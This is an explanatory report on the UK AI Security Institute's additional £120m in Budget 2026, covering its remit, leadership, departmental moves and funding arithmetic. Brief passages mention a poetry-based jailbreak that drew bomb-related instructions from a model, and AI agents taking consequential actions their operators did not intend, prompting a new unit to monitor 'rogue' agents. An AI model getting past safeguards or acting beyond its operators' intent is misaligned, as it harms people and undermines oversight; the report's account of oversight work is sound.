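# The extra £120m for the UK AI Security Institute in Budget 2026

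## The AI Security Institute and how it gets its money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, work on ways to make them safer, and tell ministers what they find. In October 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120m in the Budget, the Chancellor's annual statement of tax and spending decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as about $161m.

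### What the institute does

The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It is a research organisation without a regulator's legal powers. Its staff track the development of AI, assess dangers to national security and public safety, and look for remedies. Some are safeguards, which developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Others concern alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, or control, the effort to prevent damage if it does not. The institute also works with AI companies and shares results with allied governments. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the institute also has the task of making the evaluation of AI risk more rigorous and reliable.

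A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes every few months. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

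An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To measure ability, a tester might set a model a series of hacking exercises, or have it argue with volunteers and record how many change their minds. The institute has published large experiments on persuasion in the journal *Science*. To test safeguards, the tester must act like someone trying to misuse the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that academics in Italy, working outside the institute, used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions.

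An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with many steps under little human supervision. It receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and keeps working until it finishes or gets stuck, whereas a chatbot answers one question at a time. The same model can be used as either, but an agent is harder to test because its bad decisions can take effect at once, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent's bad decision may also come at the fortieth step of a task that looked harmless at the start.

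### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was appointed its chair on 12 June that year, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit held at Bletchley Park by Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, a recruitment page from the AI Security Institute, gives the reason as a need for technical expertise "in the heart of government". Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar institutes, according to The Star. The UK institute has continued through two changes of Prime Minister.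 Andy Burnham, the current Labour Prime Minister, credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset" at a hearing transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The institute took its present name in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference and explained it to Parliament on 24 February. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that staff work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They do not work on freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias and discrimination"; other parts of the department dealt with those subjects. Kyle announced a criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office, and named partners including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber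 Security Centre. He also promised that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed.

It is unclear how much this changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported both remarks. The criminal misuse team was new, as was the public statement of what the institute would not work on. But the word "security" did not narrow the remit to criminals and hostile states. In the same statement, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves", and he included that question in the institute's mission. It remains part of the mission. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister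 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain.

### Staff and leadership

The AI Security Institute says it has "over 100" technical staff, and the minister for AI gave much the same figure in October 2026. The total is larger. CAIF, the Cooperative AI Foundation, recruited its first chief executive from the institute that autumn and said the institute had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The two descriptions could both be accurate if much of the workforce is not technical, and the institute does recruit policy analysts and operations staff as well as researchers and engineers. Both figures are too loose to give more than a very rough budget per head, since "over 100" could mean 110 or 190.

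Many of the technical staff come from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. The policy and operations staff include people from the Prime Minister's office and the national security community.

The institute's leadership changed shortly before the Budget. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. He had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute and, before that, founded a company that managed household bills. He replaced an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the official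 biography, *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell had been there from the beginning, first as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and most recently as deputy director of the institute's research unit, although UKTN described Burnikell as a newcomer from DSIT.

A month later, at the end of September, Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons as the institute's full-time chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung had helped to build the institute's research programme. Leung's new role is vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). It is less clear who the chair is. The institute's website names Hogarth, but the page predates the August changes, since it still lists Beaumont as interim director, and the last term in DSIT's register ended in December 2025. The director who has to turn the £120m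 into staff, computing power and research had been in post for about two months when Healey announced the funding.

### Where it sits in government

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of DSIT, a division of the department with no separate legal existence. That month Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, records the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved with it. The institute's website still carried DSIT's name at the end of November.

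DSIT's science and innovation work moved to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds, and its online safety work moved to the department for culture and media. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott as its head. This body is separate from the similarly named taskforce of 2023.

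Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, speaks for the institute. Narayan had already answered questions about it in Parliament as a junior minister at DSIT, and in July became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). The July fact sheet did not assign the institute to a named minister, so the formal line of responsibility has to be inferred. Narayan and Burnham jointly announced Leung's appointment through the Cabinet Office. Narayan's speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), was published under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The minister's job appears to span the two, which would explain why AI announcements now come from either.

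Stanciuc expected people to read the reorganisation as a bet that AI policy belongs closer to the centre of government. The institute, at least, is now close to the Prime Minister. Burnham received the directors' letter of 29 November and read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs the next day.

Healey was a new Chancellor at the time of the Budget, having replaced Rachel Reeves in the July reshuffle described in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (Jones, 2026). Over the following months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which Hürriyet Daily News reported had increased the pressure on governments to regulate. In an October speech, Narayan acknowledged public anxiety about jobs and "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees.

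### How the money reaches the institute

The institute depends on taxpayers' money, which it receives through its parent department, DSIT. Every few years, the Treasury makes its longest-lasting funding decisions in a Spending Review, negotiating with each department and fixing what it may spend for several years ahead. The June 2025 review set budgets for day-to-day spending up to the financial year 2028-29 and for capital spending up to 2029-30 (a British financial year runs from April to March). DSIT's share included £240m for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

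Between reviews, the Chancellor can add to these plans or cut them in a Budget. An addition may come from higher taxes or borrowing, from a reserve that the Treasury keeps for the purpose, or from money that the government had planned to spend on something else. The government may describe the money as "additional" in any of these cases. Headlines usually give the total for the whole period, so a promise reported as £40m may add £10m a year for four years.

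Parliament must approve a department's spending even after the Chancellor has announced it in a Budget speech. Each year the Treasury presents the proposed amounts to the House of Commons in documents called Estimates, and MPs vote on totals for each department under broad headings. Ministers and officials then divide each department's total among its directorates. The institute is part of a department, so its budget is set at this last stage. If ministers quietly spent money that a Chancellor had publicly promised to the institute on something else, they would face political embarrassment but would not necessarily have broken any rule.

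The 2025 settlement gave the institute's money to DSIT, which no longer exists, so the Treasury has to transfer the budget to the Cabinet Office. Anyone following the institute's spending across several years will have to use both departments' accounts.

Government budgets also separate day-to-day spending from capital spending. Day-to-day money pays for running costs such as salaries, rent and travel. Capital money pays for things of lasting value, such as buildings and computers. The Treasury's rules treat much research and development as capital too, on the grounds that knowledge has lasting value. A research grant can therefore count as capital even though it mostly pays wages. Departments may not normally use capital money for running costs. For a body that mainly needs specialists and computing power, the split can matter nearly as much as the total, because a generous capital budget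 will not pay for a larger policy team.

After Parliament has voted the money and the department has passed it on, the institute still has to spend it. Recruiting specialists takes months, and some will need security clearance before they can start. Contracts for computing power also take time to negotiate. If the body in the example above spends only £6m of its £10m in the first year, it cannot simply keep the other £4m for later. Its department has to ask the Treasury for permission to carry money forward, and the Treasury limits how much it will allow. The £6m is the outturn, the amount a body actually spent, which can be above or below the plan. Ministers announce sums in cash terms, meaning the plain number of pounds. Because of inflation, the same sum buys less in the fourth year than in the first. Figures in real terms are adjusted for this.

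Departments report their actual spending in annual accounts, which they publish some months after the financial year ends in March. If the institute starts to spend the £120m in April 2027, the first accounts to cover a full year of that spending will appear in the summer of 2028 at the earliest. They will be the Cabinet Office's accounts, since the institute is a directorate and directorates do not usually have their own.

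## What the government announced in October 2026

The £120m first appeared in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release published online at 6am on Saturday 24 October. Healey delivered the Budget to the House of Commons on Wednesday 28 October, and the Treasury published the full Budget document that afternoon. Both dates refer to the same money, though it can look like two sums because Chancellors often release parts of a Budget early to win them separate coverage. The wording of the release is also confusing, because the Treasury wrote that Healey would announce the package "next week" and, a paragraph later, that he "has announced" it. Hürriyet Daily News dates the statement to 23 October, probably because journalists received it the evening before.

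### The release, the speech and the Budget document

The Treasury gave the institute one sentence in the release, the second in a list of four security measures. It led with jobs, local economies and new centres for chip design in Edinburgh and AI skills in Manchester. The release also quoted Healey, Narayan and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, none of whom mentioned the institute. Narayan gave most attention to a new laboratory for biological threats.

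Healey (2026) began *Budget 2026 speech* with the cost of living and the cost of doing business. He put national security in a third group of aims, alongside energy, housing and public services. On AI, he told MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer", according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*, a report for the newspaper City AM. He promised an approach built on security and on sovereignty, by which ministers mean relying less on foreign technology. Koopman's list of the Budget's measures includes the same £120m for the institute as the release.

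The Budget document, which the Treasury lays before Parliament, is the formal record and should take precedence if it differs from the release or the speech. The executive summary of HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) opens with the war in the Middle East, government borrowing and energy bills. Those opening pages include a £2.6bn measure to help households with energy costs, more than twenty times the institute's £120m. The places to check for the government's final wording on AI are the chapter "Hope for the future", which starts on page 89 and covers national security, and "Policy Decisions", which starts on page 99.

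### What the money is for

In its sentence on the institute, the Treasury listed three activities: testing new AI systems, researching what AI can do and what risks it brings, and developing technical standards. Its stated aims were that the United Kingdom should remain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks", that there should be a "shared scientific understanding", and that the standards should "ensure risks are mitigated". The activities are easier to check than the aims. An outsider can count published tests or standards, but the Treasury did not define "the forefront" or say who would share the understanding.

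The Treasury did not say when the testing would take place. Hürriyet Daily News describes the institute as testing the most powerful models before their release. Results are most useful then, because the developer can still fix a fault before the public has the model. But the Treasury's phrase "new" could also describe a system released last week. Its sentence does not commit the institute to testing every frontier model, or any particular number of them.

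The description of research is even broader. The institute already works on safeguards, alignment and control as well as measuring what models can do, and any of these could count as research into capabilities and risks. The Treasury emphasises understanding, and its wording neither promises nor rules out a large new programme to make models safer.

A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement, such as one for testing an AI system or securing it against attack. Writing standards is the only one of the three activities that the Treasury linked directly to reducing risk, but the link is weaker than the word "ensure" suggests, because the institute is not a regulator. Its standards will reduce risk only if developers choose to follow them or another body requires them to.

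In the same sentence, "additional" means on top of the £240m the institute was already due to receive under the 2025 Spending Review. "Investment" is less precise. In the Treasury's accounts it means capital spending, but in a press release it can describe almost any spending that ministers want to present well, including salaries.

### The government's reasons

HM Treasury's argument in the release was mainly economic. It said that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". It said security spending would give investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI. Koopman reports that the Treasury had in mind estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage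 points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. The Treasury also warned of risks to online safety and national security.

"As AI becomes more powerful," the minister, Narayan, said in the release, Britain must be able to protect its people. The case for spending more now therefore depends on whether the danger grows as models become more powerful and more widely used. If it grows with use, the package could add to the danger it is meant to reduce, because the Treasury wants security spending to speed up the adoption of AI. Faster adoption could still be justified, but only if protections improve at least as quickly.

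Events in the week before the announcement had also made cyber security urgent. Flaws known as PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline, Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* for the technology site The Next Web. According to Stan, Narayan told the BBC that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in public bodies' systems.

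### The other security measures

The release listed four security measures, which together come to £415m.

| Measure | Sum | Share of £415m | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 40% | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 29% | Testing, research and technical standards |
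| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | 17% | AI tools to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 14% | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British companies |

Only the institute's £120m is mainly for studying AI itself, so the £415m total overstates what Britain is spending to find out whether advanced AI is safe. The vulnerability centre, the Cyber Shield and the biosecurity laboratory will use AI as a tool. The other £65m for biosecurity would make sense even without advanced AI, since a country needs to detect and treat dangerous diseases whatever their source.

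The institute's £120m is the only one of the four items that the Treasury called "additional". The institute already has staff, equipment and a programme of work, whereas the biosecurity laboratory and the vulnerability centre are new, so it should be able to start spending sooner. The promise is also easier to check, because the institute has an earlier budget to compare it with.

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200m in model credits, which allow free use of the companies' models. The credits are not public money and do not go to the institute.

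### The National Agentic Security Unit

On Budget day Healey announced a further £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which was not among the four security measures in the release. Koopman describes the unit's task as detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit will develop ways to monitor "rogue" AI agents and deal with incidents as businesses and public services give more work to systems that can act on their own.

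The unit follows a run of incidents over the summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. The operators had given the agents a task, usually with some rules or information about their surroundings, and left them to work for hours or days with little further involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had each reported incidents.

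The unit's £40m seems to be separate from the institute's £120m, since the institute's figure was the same on 24 October, before the unit appeared, and on 28 October. It is less clear who will run the unit. The institute is a plausible host because it has people who study how agents behave and how to control them. But it also runs risky tests and has had an incident of its own, so it may not be the best body to lead the response when something goes wrong. Responding to live incidents also requires different habits from research, such as staffing a desk at night.

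If the government puts the unit inside the institute, the institute's new money would total £160m, a third more than the announced £120m. Until ministers say publicly where the unit will sit, it is safer to count the unit's money separately.

There is some tension within the package, because the unit will watch for AI agents that misbehave while the National Cyber Shield will rely on AI agents working in sensitive systems. Stan noted that the Treasury had not said when it would deploy its new cyber tools or how far they would act without human oversight.

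### Why the totals differ

Reports give different totals for the package. Stan, writing two days before the Budget, put it at more than £600m. Besides the £415m for security, Stan's list includes £60m for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and £60m for a related scheme to procure research and development. It also includes £30m for partnerships with mayoral authorities, £23m for an AI Economics Institute and £18m for a chip design academy. These items add up to £606m, not counting a further £10m a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the itemised sums at £621m in total.

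Koopman's figure on Budget day was more than £700m. By then the government had announced the £40m for the new unit and £24m for cyber security in hospitals, schools, local authorities and other public services. Adding both to £621m gives £685m, more than £15m short of Koopman's figure. The £10m a year may account for the gap, depending on how many years are counted, but this is a guess.

A total of "half a billion" probably refers to security funding alone. The four measures in the release, the new unit and the £24m for public services add up to £479m, which fairly rounds up to £500m.

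The institute's share depends on which measures are included in the total. It gets 29% of the £415m, 25% of the £479m, 19% of the £621m and about 17% of the £700m. All of these percentages are correct, so a claim that the institute received "a quarter" or "a sixth" of the money is only useful with a list of the measures counted. The totals also mix sums that cover different periods. For instance, the AI Economics Institute's £23m covers three years, while the money for studying jobs is an annual amount. Dividing the £621m or the £700m by a number of years therefore doesn't give annual spending on AI.

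### What the announcement leaves open

The most important gap in the release is that the Treasury did not say which years the £120m covers. The money would come to £60m a year over two years, or £30m a year over four. The same package gives a period for the AI Economics Institute, so the omission is not simply a matter of style. One clue is that, if the AI Security Institute receives the first of the new money in April 2027, the existing spending plans have room for two years of day-to-day spending or three of capital, though the Treasury may have had a different period in mind.

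The release also does not divide the £120m between day-to-day and capital spending. The split limits what the institute can buy and determines which of the government's fiscal rules applies. Healey told MPs that the government may borrow to invest but must cover day-to-day spending from tax receipts, a requirement the Treasury calls the stability rule. That rule is unlikely to have decided the split, because Healey expects to meet it with £15bn to spare in 2029-30, and the whole £120m would use less than 1% of that margin even if it were all spent in one year.

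The Treasury also did not divide the money among testing, research and standards. The institute could spend nine-tenths of it on testing and a few hundred thousand pounds on standards and still match the description. Leaving the split open may be sensible in a field where priorities change within months, but it means nobody can later show that one of the three activities received less than the government promised. The sentence on the institute has no target for staff, tests or publications either.

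The source of the money is also hard to trace. HM Treasury says that all policy in the Budget is "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031-32. That statement covers the Budget as a whole and does not link the £120m to a particular tax, reserve or cut elsewhere.

The Budget document is the first place to look for the missing figures, because a Budget's table of policy decisions normally gives costs year by year. However, the Treasury often groups small measures together, and £120m is small by its standards. Annex B, on government spending, starts on page 145. Departmental totals will not show the institute's funding, because it is only one part of its department. A separate figure for the institute, or a minister's answer to a written parliamentary question, would be more useful.

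The figures may also change before much of the money has been paid out. The government plans another Spending Review in 2027, when the Treasury could extend the extra funding, make it part of the institute's regular budget or let it run out.

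## How the £120m compares with the institute's earlier budgets

The £120m raises the institute's planned funding for the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30 by half, from £240m to £360m. This assumes that the Treasury pays out the whole sum within those four years, which is likely because the 2025 Spending Review set no budgets beyond them. But the government had planned to give the institute less in each of those years than in 2025-26, so the increase over the 2025-26 level is smaller than 50%.

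### The funding record

| Period | Sum | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100m | Start-up money for the taskforce |
| Rest of the decade | The 2024-25 amount, every year | Conditional promise of November 2023, with no sum attached |
| 2025-26 | £66m | Planned research budget |
| 2026-27 | £60m | Planned research budget |
| 2027-28 | £60m | Planned research budget |
| 2028-29 | £60m | Planned research budget |
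| 2029-30 | £60m | Planned research budget |
| Years not stated in the press release | £120m | Addition announced in October 2026 |

These are all promises or plans, and none of them shows what the institute actually spent.

Sunak's government announced the £100m in April 2023, shortly before the institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It was a single sum for setting up a new body, so it is more comparable to the £120m, which is also a lump sum, than to any one year's budget. The new money is 20% larger in cash terms, but prices have risen since 2023. If they rose by 3% a year, £100m then would be worth about £109m now, and the £120m would be only about 10% larger than that.

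In the November 2023 paper that introduced the AI Safety Institute, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. It also promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers. Another programme pays for that computing power, so comparisons based on the institute's own budget figures leave it out.

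The £240m comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which Labour set its own figures after winning the election of July 2024. According to Civil Service World, it was part of the more than £2bn for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. A reader of Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review* could reasonably add the two figures, because it describes the £2bn and then says that the Chancellor "further pledged" £240m for the institute.

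The same risk now applies to the £360m. Ministers may start to quote that total, but Rachel Reeves had promised two-thirds of it 16 months before Healey's Budget.

### A budget for standing still

The annual figures come from the research and development plans that DSIT (2025) published on 30 October 2025. In a footnote to the institute's line, the department wrote that the funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations" over the Spending Review period. The £240m therefore did not cover any expansion, and the £120m is the first additional money that the government has announced for the institute since those plans were published.

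The planned £60m a year was tight even for the institute to continue its existing work, as it was 9% below the £66m budget for 2025-26. DSIT did not explain the drop. The 2025-26 budget may have included one-off costs, such as equipment. Or the department may have started with a round total of £240m and divided it by four, which would explain why all four years are identical. DSIT's budgets for several other bodies vary with known costs. The Met Office's budget, for example, rises by £129m in 2027-28 because of a payment on a supercomputer.

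Of the nine organisations and programmes DSIT listed, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes were due to receive less in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports speculative science, was to rise from £184m to £400m over the same period, and DSIT said it would look for opportunities to give the agency more. Mark Ferguson of Pinsent Masons called the department as a whole arguably the biggest winner of the Spending Review, with average growth of 7.4% a year over five years.

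The institute was always a small part of the department's plans. Its £240m was about 0.4% of the £58.5bn that DSIT expected to spend on research and development over the four years, and £360m would be about 0.6%. This makes the institute cheap to expand but also easy to overlook, since a cut of several million pounds would be too small to show in the department's rounded total.

If "current operations" means the same staff doing the same amount of work, £60m a year may have been roughly enough. If it means testing the same proportion of the important new models, the cost depends on how many models developers release and how hard they are to test, neither of which the institute controls. The institute might then need part of the £120m just to cover as much of the field in 2029 as it did in 2025.

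### How much a year

The £120m is the total for several years and the £60m is for one, so the Budget did not triple the institute's annual funding to £180m. HM Treasury's press release did not say which years the £120m covers, and the annual increase depends on them. The table below assumes equal annual payments.

| Years that receive the new money | Extra per year | Annual budget in those years | Rise over £60m | Rise over £66m |
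|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30m | £90m | 50% | 36% |
| The last three, 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40m | £100m | 67% | 52% |
| The last two, 2028-29 and 2029-30 | £60m | £120m | 100% | 82% |

The four-year version would be hard to carry out because nearly seven months of 2026-27 had passed by Budget day. The institute's existing budget works out at £5m a month. To spend another £30m by the end of March, it would have to spend £11m a month from November. A body that mostly buys skilled labour could not grow that fast, although it could spend some of the money on a large computing contract or a round of grants.

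Three years is more plausible, with the money starting in April 2027 and ending with the current capital plans. An even £100m a year is a simplification, because a growing organisation usually needs less at the beginning. The Treasury could instead split the extra £120m into £20m, £40m and £60m, giving the institute annual budgets of £80m, £100m and £120m.

The two-year version could also start earlier, covering 2027-28 and 2028-29, if the new money is for day-to-day spending, because existing plans for that spending end in 2028-29. The institute would then have £120m a year for two years and drop back to £60m in the third. It would have to hire people on short contracts or risk having to dismiss them, so it might prefer to spend the money on equipment and outside research.

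All three versions total £360m over four years, so the 50% is the safest figure to quote until the government publishes a yearly breakdown. The annual budget is more useful for judging what the institute can do at any one time, such as how many teams it can employ.

### After inflation

The Treasury normally adjusts public spending for inflation using the GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, publishes a forecast of the deflator with each Budget, and the October 2026 forecast would give a more exact answer than the calculations here. These assume inflation of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target for consumer prices. The Treasury blamed the conflict in the Middle East for pushing up costs, so 2% may be too low.

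With inflation at 2% a year, the £60m planned for 2029-30 would buy what £56.5m buys in 2026-27. The total loss of purchasing power over the four years would be about £7m, which is small compared with the extra £120m.

The drop from £66m matters more. Keeping the 2025-26 budget level with inflation would have taken about £67m in 2026-27, rising to £71m in 2029-30, or £277m in all. The government had budgeted £240m, so £37m of the new money, nearly a third, only makes up for a planned cut. The other £83m is growth, and brings the total to £360m, about 30% more than the £277m. With inflation at 3%, the shortfall would be £44m and the growth about 27%.

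If the £66m included one-off costs, £60m is the better starting point, and keeping it level with inflation from 2026-27 would take about £247m. The new total is 46% higher. At 2% inflation, the real increase is therefore between 30% and 46%, depending on what the institute bought in 2025-26.

In the three-year version, a budget of £100m in 2029-30 would be worth about £94m in 2026-27 prices. The £100m would be 67% higher than the £60m originally planned for that year but, after inflation, only 40% higher than the 2025-26 budget. These are all large increases for a public body, but they are smaller than the headline figures because the government set the institute's earlier plan so low.

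The GDP deflator may also be a poor measure of the institute's costs. The institute competes for staff with AI companies, where pay doesn't closely follow average prices. It also buys computing power, which is getting cheaper per calculation, but its tests are getting larger. If specialists' pay rises by 8% a year, the institute can afford fewer of them than these calculations suggest.

### Research budgets, total budgets and actual spending

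The £60m a year is a research and development budget, and the institute's total budget may be larger. The £240m is probably capital money, since it pays for research and the plan runs to 2029-30. If so, some other costs, such as pay for officials who brief ministers, may come out of a separate day-to-day budget. If those costs were £10m a year, the four-year baseline would be £280m, and the £120m would raise it by 43% instead of 50%.

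People also make the opposite mistake of treating one programme as the whole budget. The AI Security Institute advertises more than £15m in grant funding, and in March 2025 the UK government launched a £5m Challenge Fund for outside researchers working on AI security. These sums cover only parts of the institute's work, so comparing the £120m with the £5m fund would wrongly suggest that the institute's money had grown 24-fold.

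The institute's spending could differ from any of these plans. DSIT called its research figures "a guide" and warned that they would not necessarily match actual spending. The department wanted to be able to move money between years when a project ran late, reallocate it when a programme underspent, and withdraw it from work that was not producing results. With that flexibility, it could give the institute more or less than £60m in a year.

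DSIT, the institute's parent department, spent £735.5m less than its estimate in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office (2025). That is more than six times the £120m and about 12 times the institute's planned annual budget of £60m. The figure does not show that the institute itself underspent, since DSIT ran far larger programmes, and a delay to one of them could leave hundreds of millions unspent. But with a departmental underspend this large, there is little reason to treat the planned £60m as money spent.

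The July 2026 reorganisation is another reason for caution about 2026-27. Computer Weekly reported that peers had asked in the House of Lords what would happen to science and technology funding while the new business department got going. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, pointed to Narayan's new role as AI minister. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, so it may escape the worst of the disruption in the business department. But it still had to change departments, and then directors, in the middle of a financial year, which can easily put a body behind on hiring and contracts.

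Because the government is free to move money, it could pay the full £120m and still leave the institute with less than £360m by trimming the original £240m. If the Cabinet Office moved £5m a year from that baseline to something else, the institute would be £100m better off over four years, and ministers could still correctly say they had delivered £120m. The Treasury is flexible about what "additional" refers to. In the same Budget, it claimed more than £120bn of "additional investment" across government, measured against the previous government's plans. For the institute, the fair comparison is with the £240m, which was the plan in force when Healey made the promise.

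### Foreign institutes and AI companies

Britain has put more money into its institute than the United States or the European Union initially put into theirs. In the spending law of March 2024, Congress let the government use up to $10m to set up the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That is about £7.5m at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used for the £120m, or an eighth of the UK institute's planned budget for one year.

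The European AI Office reportedly began in 2024 with about €46.5m, or roughly £40m at the time, which the European Commission took from existing budgets. Both figures are most fairly compared with Britain's £100m of start-up money, and they are too old to show how the three bodies rank at the end of 2026.

The budgets also pay for different jobs. The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a large federal laboratory whose staff and facilities it can draw on, and other parts of the US government do related work on national security. Much of the European AI Office's effort goes into enforcing the EU's AI Act, which is legal work that the UK institute has no power to do. A smaller budget at either body therefore doesn't mean that the US or the EU spends less on AI safety overall. The figures do suggest that Britain chose early on to pay for a large specialist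 team of its own.

The institute is tiny compared with the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7bn (more than £5bn) on computing power in 2024. The institute's £120m would have covered about eight days of that spending, and AI companies have grown enormously since then.

The gap means that the institute could not build a frontier model to study, and that an AI company can outbid it for almost any researcher. But £120m may still be enough for testing, because OpenAI's spending covered training new models and answering the questions of hundreds of millions of users, which a tester does not have to do. A more useful comparison would be with what AI companies spend on testing the safety of their own models, but they seldom publish that figure.

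### Where to trace the money

The new money could first appear in the Estimates. If the institute is to receive any of the £120m in 2026-27, the Cabinet Office will need to include it in the Supplementary Estimates, which revise the year's budgets and normally come out early in the new year. These should also record the transfer of the institute's existing budget from DSIT. Funding that starts in April 2027 will first appear in the Main Estimates for 2027-28.

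Each department publishes a memorandum explaining its Estimates in plainer language, which is usually the better place to look. DSIT's memorandum for the 2025-26 Supplementary Estimates separates day-to-day from capital spending and breaks each down by area. The department's main day-to-day budget alone was £1,177.5m, so a body with £60m a year could easily be counted under a broader heading and not listed separately. A change in that heading's total would be weak evidence of a change in the institute's budget, because other programmes under it could also have grown or shrunk.

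DSIT (2026) published its annual accounts for 2025-26 on 14 July 2026, days before its abolition. They give the department's actual spending for the last full year before the reorganisation and the new money, when the institute had a planned budget of £66m. The institute's actual spending that year is the best baseline for judging later growth. If it spent only £55m, for instance, then spending £100m in 2028-29 would be a much bigger expansion than the plans imply, and harder to manage.

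For later years, the Cabinet Office's accounts should be the right ones to use. There is some room for confusion because *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asking for an update on AI matters, addressed Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. However, the institute's budget sits with the department that houses the institute, whatever other posts the minister holds. When work moves between departments, government accounts normally restate the previous year's figures as if the move had already happened. The Cabinet Office's 2026-27 accounts may therefore contain a restated figure for 2025-26, which would allow a like-for-like comparison of the two years.

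The research plans of October 2025 may not have a direct successor. The institute and DSIT's old science budget now belong to different departments, so the next list of research budgets could leave the institute out. That would not mean it had lost its funding. If none of these documents shows the institute's budget separately, an MP can ask the minister for the planned budget and the outturn for each year since 2023-24, split into day-to-day and capital spending. The MP would also need to ask how much of each year's budget comes from the £120m, since a single total would not show whether the baseline had changed.

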